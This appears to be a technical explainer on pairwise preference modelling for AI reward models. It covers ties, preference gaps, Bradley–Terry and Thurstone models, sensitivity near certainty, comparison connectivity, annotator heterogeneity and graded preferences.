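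For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt, with "tie" as an allowed answer. They trained one reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and another with the Rao–Kupper loss. The Bradley–Terry model gave many tied pairs large reward gaps, while the Rao–Kupper model gave ties gaps near zero and kept large gaps for clear wins. The team set $\nu = 5$ by hand, which means the model gives equally good videos a two-thirds chance of a tie. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same loss and the same value of $\nu$ for its video reward model.

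The method has also been used with language models. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model writes several moral arguments, which are compared in a tournament that allows ties. Each argument's reward for reinforcement learning is its Rao–Kupper strength, estimated from the results, minus a penalty for length.

Whether ties help depends a good deal on how developers obtain and use them. Chen and colleagues created near-ties for a translation task by sampling 32 translations of each sentence and taking the two with the closest automatic quality scores. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the trained model worse. Versions of DPO built on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which treat the pairs as ties, avoided this harm. The ties also kept the policy closer to the reference policy, as one would expect, because a tie trains the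 policy to leave the odds between two responses unchanged.

*SoliReward* (2025), another paper on video, infers ties from separate labels of each video as good or bad, without direct comparisons. Treating two good videos as tied was useful, but treating two bad ones as tied made the reward model less able to discriminate. That is plausible, since one bad video can be much worse than another.

In *EditReward* (2025), a paper on image editing, two tied images can have opposite strengths, such as one following the instructions better and the other looking better. The method turns each such tie into two training examples, one with each image as the winner. If the reward model had only a single overall score, this would amount to giving each image half a win. The treatment of ties sometimes makes little difference. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how simple game environments change,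 compared leaving ties out with labelling them 0.5 and found small effects whose direction varied by game.

Allowing ties also changes what a reward model's accuracy means. The best-known accuracy figures for the reward model in *Omni-Reward* (2025) are 73.7% when the benchmark leaves out tied pairs and 65.4% when "tie" is a possible answer. The accuracy of random guessing would also drop, from 50% to 33%, so the lower figure doesn't mean the model is worse.

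### Relatives in other fields

The dueling-bandit literature often uses $p - 1/2$, which ranges from −1/2 to 1/2 and, without ties, is half the preference gap. Busa-Fekete and colleagues treat it as a measure of how hard it is to tell which option is better. The uncertainty of an estimated win share shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving $p - 1/2$ roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to identify the winner. Both $p - 1/2$ and the preference gap are often written as $\Delta$, which makes factor-of-two errors easy to make.

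In voting theory, *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) defines the majority margin of $x$ over $y$ as the number of voters who rank $x$ above $y$ minus the number who rank $y$ above $x$. Dividing this margin by the number of voters gives the electorate's preference gap. Margins of 2 among 10 voters and 200 among 1,000 both correspond to a gap of 0.2, although the second is much better evidence about any wider population. Work on language models also uses "margin" for other quantities. For example, Chen and colleagues call the reward gap a "reward margin", and a target margin is a lead that a training loss requires.

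Statisticians use an almost identical pair of quantities to compare two groups of measurements. The probability of superiority is the chance that a random member of one group has a higher value than a random member of the other. Cliff's delta is that probability minus the chance that the first member has a lower value. A random man is taller than a random woman about 92% of the time, so Cliff's delta for height is about 0.84. *Decentralized community-integrated research sites drive higher randomization rates*, a study of recruitment to a clinical trial, gives the usual formula, which divides by the total number of pairs, including ties.

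Cliff's delta uses the same arithmetic as the preference gap but compares different pairs of scores. In the earlier example, a strict annotator scores two responses 5 and 6, and a generous one scores them 8 and 9. Both prefer the second response, so its preference gap is 1. Cliff's delta compares every score of the second response with every score of the first, including scores from different annotators. The strict annotator's 6 for the second response is lower than the generous annotator's 8 for the first, so the second response has three wins and one loss, and Cliff's delta is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. It is lower than the preference gap only because the annotators differ in strictness.

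### The gap and the log-odds near certainty

The log-odds are another way to rescale a preference probability around an even contest. Without ties, they are a function of the gap:

$$\log\frac{p}{1 - p} = \log\frac{1 + D}{1 - D}.$$

With half-credit for ties, the right-hand side still holds, and Mao uses the same expression for clinical trials.

| Preference probability | Preference gap | Log-odds |
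|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

Near an even contest, the log-odds are about twice the gap, but near certainty they grow much faster than the gap. Raising the preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 changes just 9 verdicts in 1,000 and adds only 0.018 to the gap, but it adds 2.31 to the log-odds. That is more than five times the log-odds increase from 0.5 to 0.6, a step that changes 100 verdicts in 1,000. Each changed verdict moves the gap by the same amount, whereas the log-odds depend on the ratio of wins to losses. Once losses are rare, each further tenfold cut in the chance of losing adds about 2.3 to the log-odds.

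Which behaviour is preferable depends on what a loss means. If a response loses only when it contains a dangerous mistake, the difference between one loss in 100 and one in 1,000 is important, but the gap barely changes. If a loss means that a reader preferred the other poem, satisfying nine more readers in 1,000 matters no more when nearly all of them already prefer the response than when about half do.

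The log-odds are also much harder to estimate at the extremes. If a response loses one comparison in 1,000, its estimated log-odds are 6.91. A second loss lowers them to 6.21 but lowers the estimated gap only from 0.998 to 0.996. If the response never loses, which easily happens by chance when a pair has only a few labels, the estimated gap is 1 and the estimated log-odds are infinite.

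## From reward differences to preference probabilities

Most reward models convert reward gaps into preference probabilities with the Bradley–Terry rule, $p(y \succ y') = \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$. Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. One derivation assumes that annotators perceive the quality of each response with some random error.

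### Scores with noise

Suppose an annotator perceives the reward of $y$ as $r(y) + \varepsilon$ and that of $y'$ as $r(y') + \varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are independent random errors. She chooses whichever response seems better, so

$$p(y \succ y') = \Pr\big(\varepsilon' - \varepsilon < r(y) - r(y')\big).$$

The rest depends on how the errors are distributed. Thurstone took them to be normal. The difference between two normal errors is also normal, which gives the formula in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025):

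$$p(y \succ y') = \Phi\left(\frac{r(y) - r(y')}{\sqrt{s^2 + s'^2}}\right).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the standard deviations of the two errors, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

The Bradley–Terry rule follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The perceived reward of $y$ then falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-w e^{-t})$, where $w = e^{r(y)}$, and the same holds for $y'$ with $w' = e^{r(y')}$. To get the probability that $y$ wins, one takes each value $t$ that $y$ might have, multiplies its density by the chance that $y'$ falls below it, and integrates:

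$$p(y \succ y') = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w e^{-t} \exp\big(-(w + w')e^{-t}\big)\, dt = \frac{w}{w + w'} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big).$$

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe a psychological motivation for the normal and Gumbel distributions that goes back to Thompson and Singh in 1967. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution is close to normal. If it is the strongest of them, its distribution is typically Gumbel. It is hard to say which better describes what happens when someone reads two poems.

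The errors can represent inconsistency within one person or differences between people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses them to model a decision-maker who may answer differently when asked the same question again. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) instead gives each annotator a fixed bias towards or against each response, so all the randomness comes from who does the labelling. Both interpretations lead to the same formula.

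For moderate preference probabilities, the choice between normal and Gumbel errors matters little, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar. If 80% of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ and 70% prefer $b$ to $c$, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 90.3% prefer $a$ to $c$, and Thurstone's model with equal errors implies 91.4%. The two models differ much more near certainty. If $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$ 99% of the time each, $a$ loses to $c$ about once in 9,800 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 600,000 under Thurstone.

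Thurstone's formula also allows some responses to have noisier rewards than others. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ have average rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for $a$ and 0.5 for the others, perhaps because $a$ is a joke that people either love or hate. Then $b$ beats $c$ 92% of the time, but $a$ beats $c$ only 83% of the time, even though $a$ has a higher average reward than $b$. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, because in that model a larger reward gap always means a higher preference probability.

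The independence of the errors is a stronger assumption than it looks. Let $b$ be a poem with a spelling mistake, $a$ the same poem with the mistake corrected, and $c$ a different poem. Perhaps 99% of readers prefer $a$ to $b$, and half prefer $b$ to $c$. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that 99% prefer $a$ to $c$, though correcting one word is unlikely to win over almost everyone who preferred $c$ to $b$. A reader's errors for $a$ and $b$ are almost identical and cancel when she compares them, so even a tiny reward gap determines her choice. Thurstone's general law in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* could account for this because it includes a correlation between the errors, which the standard reward-modelling formula omits.

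### Zero points and units

Comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards, not the zero point of the reward scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that even the gaps are fixed only if chains of comparisons connect all the responses. If annotators compare $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$, but never compare across the two pairs, adding 10 to the rewards of both $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the predicted probability for any comparison they made.

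Even when the comparisons connect all the responses, the best scores may not be finite. If a response wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so its best score is infinite. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for finite scores, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group. Statisticians can avoid the problem by adding a penalty for large scores.

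Preference datasets for language models usually fail Ford's condition. Sun and colleagues point out that a response typically appears in only one comparison, so it has either no wins or no losses. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model can still score these responses because it computes every score from the text with the same network, so a comparison of two poems also affects the scores of other poems. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a neural network trained this way recovers the true reward up to a constant.

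The unit of reward comes from the noise. If the Gumbel errors have scale $b$, the rule becomes

$$p(y \succ y') = \sigma\left(\frac{r(y) - r(y')}{b}\right),$$

and doubling all the rewards along with $b$ changes nothing observable. Reward models set $b = 1$ by convention, so a preference probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. Under Thurstone's model with $s^2 + s'^2 = 1$, it corresponds to a gap of 0.84, and on the Elo scale that chess players use, to 241 points.

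The same two responses can therefore have different reward gaps in two annotator pools that agree about quality. If a careful pool prefers one response with probability 0.88, the reward gap is 2. A careless pool with twice as much noise prefers it with probability 0.73, and a reward model trained on its labels learns a gap of 1. Halving the penalty $\tau$ would correct for this during policy training. But if annotators are careless about code and careful about poems, no single value of $\tau$ corrects for both.

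### The tanh identity and the addition rule

The preference gap has an especially simple form under the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\Delta = r(y) - r(y')$. Since there are no ties,

$$D(y, y') = 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1 = \frac{1 - e^{-\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\right).$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The preference gap is about half the reward gap when the reward gap is small, and it levels off as the reward gap grows. Reward gaps of 1, 2 and 4 give preference gaps of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96.

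*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses this form to handle wrong labels, because reversing a label only changes the sign of the tanh. If a random 10% of labels are reversed, every preference gap shrinks by 20%, for instance from 0.6 to 0.48. The reward gap shrinks by a proportion that increases with its size. In this example, it falls by about a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.05.

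Reward gaps add up along a chain, since $r(a) - r(c)$ equals $r(a) - r(b)$ plus $r(b) - r(c)$. Applying the standard formula for the tanh of a sum gives the rule for preference gaps:

$$D(a, c) = \frac{D(a, b) + D(b, c)}{1 + D(a, b)\,D(b, c)}.$$

Physicists use the same formula to add velocities in special relativity, with speeds expressed as fractions of the speed of light. It keeps the total below 1 for the same reason.

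With $p(a \succ b) = 0.8$ and $p(b \succ c) = 0.7$, the preference gaps are 0.6 and 0.4. The rule gives a combined gap of $1/1.24 \approx 0.806$, so $p(a \succ c) \approx 0.903$. Multiplying the odds gives $4 \times \tfrac{7}{3} = \tfrac{28}{3}$, which corresponds to the same probability, $\tfrac{28}{31} \approx 0.903$. Adding the gaps instead would give 1, which would mean $a$ is certain to beat $c$.

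The Bradley–Terry model allows no other value, so if annotators compare $a$ with $c$ directly and 80% choose $a$, no set of rewards can reproduce all three percentages. The model becomes more restrictive as responses are added. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only nine adjustable numbers, because one of the ten rewards just sets the zero point.

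The rule is also sufficient. If it holds for every three responses and no preference is completely certain, we can pick any response $c$, give it a score of 0, and score every other response by its log-odds against $c$. The log-odds of $a$ against $b$ then equal the difference between their scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues credit this derivation to I. J. Good in 1955. It doesn't assume Gumbel errors, so evidence against them as an account of annotators' psychology would not by itself refute the model. The model would be refuted by evidence that the odds don't multiply as the rule requires, and a preference cycle is the most extreme case.

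### Small changes near certainty

When preferences are strong, small changes in the probabilities given to the rule can greatly change its result. Suppose $p(b \succ c) = 0.01$. If $p(a \succ b) = 0.99$, the odds of $a$ against $c$ are $99 \times \tfrac{1}{99} = 1$, so $p(a \succ c) = 0.5$. Raising $p(a \succ b)$ to 0.999, a change of 9 verdicts in 1,000, raises the odds to $\tfrac{999}{99} \approx 10.1$ and $p(a \succ c)$ to 0.91.

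Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how fast one probability changes with another. Their formula for the Bradley–Terry model can be written as

$$\frac{\partial\, p(a \succ c)}{\partial\, p(a \succ b)} = \frac{p(a \succ c)\,\big(1 - p(a \succ c)\big)}{p(a \succ b)\,\big(1 - p(a \succ b)\big)},$$

with $p(b \succ c)$ held fixed. At the starting point above, this is $0.25/0.0099$, or about 25. It is large only if $a$ against $b$ is nearly certain while $a$ against $c$ is not, which means that $b$ is either much worse than both or much better than both.

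That situation could easily arise with factual questions. Let $a$ and $c$ be two correct answers about the South African president, and $b$ a wrong one, and suppose that annotators compare $a$ and $c$ only with $b$, never with each other. The predicted preference between $a$ and $c$ then depends entirely on how often each loses to $b$. If $a$ loses once in 100 comparisons and $c$ loses twice, the model predicts that $a$ beats $c$ with probability 0.67, even though one misclick could account for the whole difference.

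Misclicks can also hide a real difference. If the true probabilities of beating $b$ are 0.999 for $a$ and 0.99 for $c$, but annotators accidentally reverse 1% of labels, the observed probabilities are about 0.989 and 0.980. The implied probability that $a$ beats $c$ falls from 0.91 to 0.65.

In the paper's example, two models learn slightly different probabilities that $a$ beats $b$, 0.9999 and 0.9801, from data in which that probability is 0.99. With $p(b \succ c) = 0.02$, the second model predicts a 0.50 probability that $a$ beats $c$. The paper gives 0.96 for the first model, but its formula yields 0.995, so the two predictions differ by more than the paper states.

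How common such cases are depends on the data. If all combinations of $p(a \succ b)$ and $p(b \succ c)$ were equally likely, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the size of the sensitive region implies that the rate of change would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and exceed 10 in about 0.3%. But preference datasets aren't uniform, and a dataset full of comparisons between good and terrible responses would have many more of these cases.

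Other noise distributions don't remove the problem. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the rate of change can be arbitrarily large for any smooth, symmetric model in which the probability rises steadily with the reward gap and approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes. The size of the effect varies by model. In the example with 0.99 and 0.999, Thurstone's model with equal errors moves $p(a \succ c)$ from 0.5 to 0.78 instead of 0.91.

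To test whether trained language models behave this way, researchers used DPO to train Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples that compared them, and the share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. No example compared the first with the third. The researchers then asked each trained model 200 times whether it preferred the first animal or the third. Fairly small changes in the training data moved the models from almost never choosing the first animal to almost always choosing it.

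The experiment is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Some swings happened where the theory predicts little sensitivity, which Xu and Kankanhalli think may be due to existing biases in the language model or to difficulties in optimisation. DPO can also produce steep swings because, with $\beta = 0.1$ and an evenly split reference policy, the best policy raises the preference odds to the tenth power. At a preference probability of 0.6, that policy gives the preferred answer 98% of the time.

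Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and keeping predictions stable. They also suggest collecting rankings of three or more responses, which are less sensitive by their measure but cost more. When it matters whether people prefer $a$ or $c$, the simplest remedy is to have them compare the two directly.

### When the data fit the model, and what training finds when they don't

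Pukdee and colleagues start from the frequencies of the recorded triples and ask when a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce them. Their answer is that each response must have a positive number $h(y)$ such that, for every pair in the data,

$$\frac{\text{frequency of } y \text{ beating } y'}{\text{frequency of } y' \text{ beating } y} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}.$$

The reward is then $\log h(y)$. This restates the multiplication of odds in terms of data.

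They also note that drawing the winner and the loser independently of each other, given the prompt, guarantees the condition. Suppose the winner is A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the loser is A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A beats B with frequency $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ and loses to B with frequency $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, so its odds against B are 2.5. B's odds against C are also 2.5, and A's odds against C are $0.25/0.04 = 6.25$, which is 2.5 squared. In general, a response's reward is the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to be drawn as the winner than as the loser. Conversely, any set of Bradley–Terry preferences could have come from independent draws of this kind, although the actual data need not have been collected this way.

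A developer can create this independence by taking all the winners from a strong model and all the losers from a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, even though nobody has compared the responses. The reward measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one, which may depend as much on length or formatting as on quality.

If the condition fails, training still produces rewards, and Pukdee and colleagues show what they are. The usual loss for a triple is $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner. Consider a pair in which $y$ wins with true probability $\omega$, and let $q$ be the model's probability. The average loss on that pair is

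$$-\omega \log q - (1 - \omega)\log(1 - q) = H(\omega) + \omega \log\frac{\omega}{q} + (1 - \omega)\log\frac{1 - \omega}{1 - q}.$$

The entropy $H(\omega)$ measures how unpredictable the labels are and doesn't depend on the model. The other two terms make up the KL divergence from the true probability to the model's, which is zero when $q = \omega$ and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the data, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

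Because pairs are weighted by frequency, the developer's choice of which pairs to compare can change the predicted probabilities even when annotators' preferences stay the same. Take the impossible case above, with $p(a \succ b) = 0.8$, $p(b \succ c) = 0.7$ and $p(a \succ c) = 0.8$. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the closest model has probabilities of 0.751, 0.651 and 0.849, each wrong by about five points. If they compare $a$ with $c$ only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the closest model has 0.791, 0.691 and 0.894, so the predicted preference for $a$ over $c$ rises by more than four points.

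KL divergence also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true probability is 0.9, a prediction of 0.99 has nearly five times the divergence of a prediction of 0.81, although both are off by 0.09.

### Reward margins and connected comparisons

Real datasets are finite, so training only approximates the true preferences, even when a Bradley–Terry model can represent them. Pukdee and colleagues measure a learned reward's accuracy as the share of pairs it orders correctly, and show that this accuracy depends on two properties of the problem.

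The margin is the absolute size of the true reward gap between two responses. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the estimate still ranks the responses correctly. An error of 0.5 can't reverse a true gap of 1.5, but it can reverse one of 0.2.

Connectivity measures how well the comparisons in the data constrain the rewards of the test responses, which are the ones to be ranked. It is calculated by finding two reward functions that give nearly the same reward gaps on the pairs in the data but differ as much as possible on the test responses. If the two functions differ greatly there, connectivity is low, because the data provide little evidence for choosing between them.

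When each response has its own score, connectivity depends only on which pairs annotators compare and how often. For four responses and a fixed total number of comparisons, comparing all six pairs equally often gives 3.4 times the connectivity of comparing only $a$ with $b$, $b$ with $c$ and $c$ with $d$. Connectivity is zero if the responses split into two groups with no comparisons between them.

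The main result combines the two. With high probability, for any threshold $k > 0$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\geq\; \Pr\big(\text{margin} \geq k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2 \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the connectivity and $C$ is larger for more flexible reward models and smaller for larger datasets. Suppose 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 0.2, and the last term is 0.15 at that threshold. At least 75% of pairs are then in the right order, and doubling the connectivity would raise the guarantee to 82.5%.

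Larger margins also have a drawback, because $C$ depends on how large the rewards can be. When the reward gap is large, the responses are easy to order, but the label carries little information about the exact size of the gap because the outcome is almost certain. The factor that accounts for this falls from about 0.1 if rewards lie between −1 and 1 to less than 0.0001 if they lie between −5 and 5. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own error bound and recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

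Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data, where they knew the true rewards. They generated 16 random vectors of 128 numbers each, which served as both prompts and responses. A small neural network with random weights turned each vector into eight numbers. The true reward was the cosine similarity between the network's outputs for the prompt and the response, a measure of alignment that ranges from −1 to 1. They drew winners and losers independently, with probabilities chosen to match that reward. They trained a second network of the same design on the triples and measured its accuracy over all pairs, repeating each test with five random seeds.

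To test the effect of margins, they replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, so that the rewards of neighbouring responses always differed by 0.125. Networks trained on data from the evenly spaced rewards were considerably more accurate when triples were scarce. The advantage was greatest on pairs whose original rewards were closest, and it shrank with more data.

To test connectivity, they varied how they drew the losing responses, from mostly bad ones through an even mixture to mostly good ones. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity reliably coincided with low accuracy. High connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. This is consistent with the theory, because connectivity reflects the worst case among all possible reward functions, and the true one may be easier to learn.

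They also searched for the distribution of losers that would maximise connectivity, and compared it with uniform sampling after multiplying all the rewards by various factors. The optimised distribution improved accuracy only when the rewards were large, because with small rewards the margins were too narrow for better-connected comparisons to help.

These conditions were favourable. There were 16 items, the learner had exactly the right structure, and the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model by construction. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that the results are harder to apply to language models, because choosing comparisons by their margins requires knowing the rewards that the comparisons are meant to reveal.

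### Ranking correctly without the model

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model can be useful even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would select the same response as the true reward itself, even though it might imply quite different preference probabilities.

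A weaker assumption than the sigmoid is that annotators choose the better response with probability at least one half, and that this probability rises with the true reward gap. Both the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's model with equal errors satisfy this assumption. Under it, a reward model that agrees with the annotators' choices often enough must also put most pairs in their true order.

This leads them to a simpler training method. A classifier takes one response at a time, rather than scoring two together, and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The predicted log-odds of a win serve as the reward. They report that such classifiers were effective in experiments with more than 12,000 training runs.

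The guarantee covers fewer cases than the argument does, because it requires the reward model to match more than 85% of the labels. If the labels for the average pair split 70 to 30, no reward model can match more than 70% of new labels.

The order of the rewards is also not enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the trained policy depends on the size of the reward gap. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.5 and $\tau = 1$, doubling every reward keeps the order the same but raises the better response's probability from 62% to 73%.

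The weaker assumption can fail even without a cycle. Suppose that 51% of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, 99% prefer $b$ to $c$, and 60% prefer $a$ to $c$. A majority prefers $a$ to both $b$ and $c$, but $a$ beats $c$ much less often than $b$ does. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model ranks $b$ first and gives $a$ only a 36% chance of beating $b$. The order that agrees with the most labels ranks $a$ first and matches 70.0% of them, compared with 69.3% for the order $b$, $a$, $c$.

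## Whether a larger gap means a stronger preference

The percentage of annotators who prefer one response to another doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. Standard reward modelling nevertheless converts a 98% preference rate into a reward gap of 3.89, much as if the preferred response were far better.

The usual argument for reading strength into the preference gap has three premises:

1. People choose noisily, so they sometimes pick the response they value less.
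2. The noise matters less when the difference in value is large.
3. The noise is alike across pairs and people.

If all three hold, a larger preference gap shows a larger difference in value.

### Noise within one person

The repeated-choice test described earlier suggests that people choose noisily, and *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites many more such tests. But some preferences hardly waver, and the argument doesn't apply to them. In the earlier example of a divided population, the preference gap is 0.2 whether people care a great deal or barely at all.

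The premise that noise matters less for large differences also has strong support. People pick the brighter of two lights more reliably when the lights differ more. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. Studies of favourite colours and gambles have found similar results.

Inferring a stronger preference from a larger gap assumes that the noise is similar across comparisons, which is a weak premise. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a response. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone prefers the improved version in both cases, so both preference gaps are close to 1, although the second improvement matters far more. The gap for the spelling correction is so large because the noise almost cancels,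 as with the corrected poem earlier.

This becomes a practical problem when training for better responses to one prompt means worse responses to another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model is better on a medical prompt by 100 units of value, and another is better on two other prompts by 0.2 units each, so the second model wins two prompts out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only data on which response won can always select the most preferred model.

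Noise can also be lopsided. Suppose someone perceives A as better than B by 1 unit 70% of the time, and as worse by 3 units the other 30%. She chooses A 70% of the time, but on average she values it 0.2 units less than B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that we can't infer anything about preferences from choices without some assumption about the noise, and that the results can depend on which assumption we make. They cite a study of choices between gambles in which the best-fitting theory of decision-making depended on whether the researchers allowed the amount of noise to vary.

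### A majority with mild preferences

Differences between people cause trouble even if the noise is identical for everyone. Suppose two-thirds of people have a reward gap of +2 in favour of A, the other third have a gap of −6, and each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Then

$$p(A \succ B) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\sigma(2) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\sigma(-6) \approx 0.588,$$

so A wins 59% of comparisons. The average reward gap, however, is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\times 6 \approx -0.67$, which favours B. The minority's strong preference counts for little because the sigmoid flattens out. At a gap of −6 a person already chooses B more than 99% of the time, so caring even more could hardly change her choices.

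A reward model trained on these comparisons learns a gap of +0.36. It would learn the same gap from a population in which everyone mildly prefers A, by 0.36. Halpern and colleagues state more generally that populations with the same preference probabilities can differ in average welfare unless the function that converts reward gaps to probabilities is a straight line.

This example satisfies the premise about noise. It has the same structure as the model in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), where annotators have their own utilities but their noise has a common scale. The argument therefore also requires people's values to be the same or similar.

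The figure of −6 depends on the common scale. If the minority had a gap of only −2 but chose with a third of the noise, they would have the same choice probabilities, but the average gap would be +0.67 instead of −0.67. Asking each person the same question a thousand times wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, make the same point about a model in which the choice probabilities depend only on the product of the value difference and a measure of the person's caution.

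### Where the approximation is reasonable

Equal noise is a more defensible assumption within one task and one annotator pool. If similar people follow the same instructions to compare summaries of news articles, the noise probably doesn't vary greatly from pair to pair. A pair with a preference gap of 0.8 will then usually involve a larger difference in value than one with a gap of 0.2. Comparing a gap for summaries with a gap for medical answers would be much riskier.

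Disagreement between people also distorts the learned reward gap less when preferences are mild, because the sigmoid is nearly straight around zero. If the two groups above had reward gaps of +1 and −1, the average gap would be 0.33 and the reward model would learn a gap of 0.31.

One experiment suggests that the preference gap carries useful information about preference strength. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. The model was trained to give larger reward gaps to pairs on which more annotators agreed. It scored 3.0 percentage points higher on the benchmark RewardBench 2 than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and it matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. The method may have helped only by giving less weight to unreliable labels, so the result doesn't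 prove that agreement measures strength.

### Asking how much better

Developers can also ask annotators how much better one response is than the other. Some datasets include grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", but it is not obvious how to train on them. One earlier method converts "significantly better" into a soft label of 0.95 and "negligibly better" into 0.65, which assumes that the strength of a preference and its probability are the same.

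Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn what the grades mean from the data. Their model adds noise to the reward gap $\Delta$ and picks the grade according to which interval the result falls in. For a grade $k$ in favour of the first response,

$$p(\text{grade } k \text{ or higher}) = \sigma(\Delta - \zeta_k),$$

where training sets the thresholds $\zeta_k$ together with the rewards. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for "worse" mirror those for "better". With one threshold on each side, this is the Rao–Kupper model of ties.

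Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A reward gap of 2 then gives a 27% chance of "significantly better", 35% of "better" and 20% of "slightly better". The remaining 18% covers ties and verdicts for the other response.

Suppose that every annotator calls a spelling correction "slightly better". The best-fitting reward gap is 1, the middle of that interval, so the model correctly treats the improvement as small. But it also predicts that the corrected version wins only 62% of comparisons, when it actually wins all of them. Using the grades makes the estimate of strength more accurate but the predicted probability less accurate, because the model still assumes the same noise for every pair.

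Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets with seven grades from −3 to +3. On 448 test comparisons from HelpSteer2, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best results for reward models trained by older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, were 16.1% and 48.7%. Guessing evenly among the seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time. Accuracy on validation data was higher, about 55% and 85%, so it seems to depend a good deal on the sample.

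The symmetric model had the highest average score in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. On the benchmark RewardBench, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a Bradley–Terry model, and the average reward gap in its errors was 0.5 instead of 3.8. Part of the difference in reward gaps may only reflect a smaller reward scale, because the training penalises large thresholds and so tends to keep the rewards small too.

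Grades have no natural unit, and they again depend on how strict or generous the annotator is. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much money they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing between the responses. One high value was 6.34, for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures, and one low value was 0.13, for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

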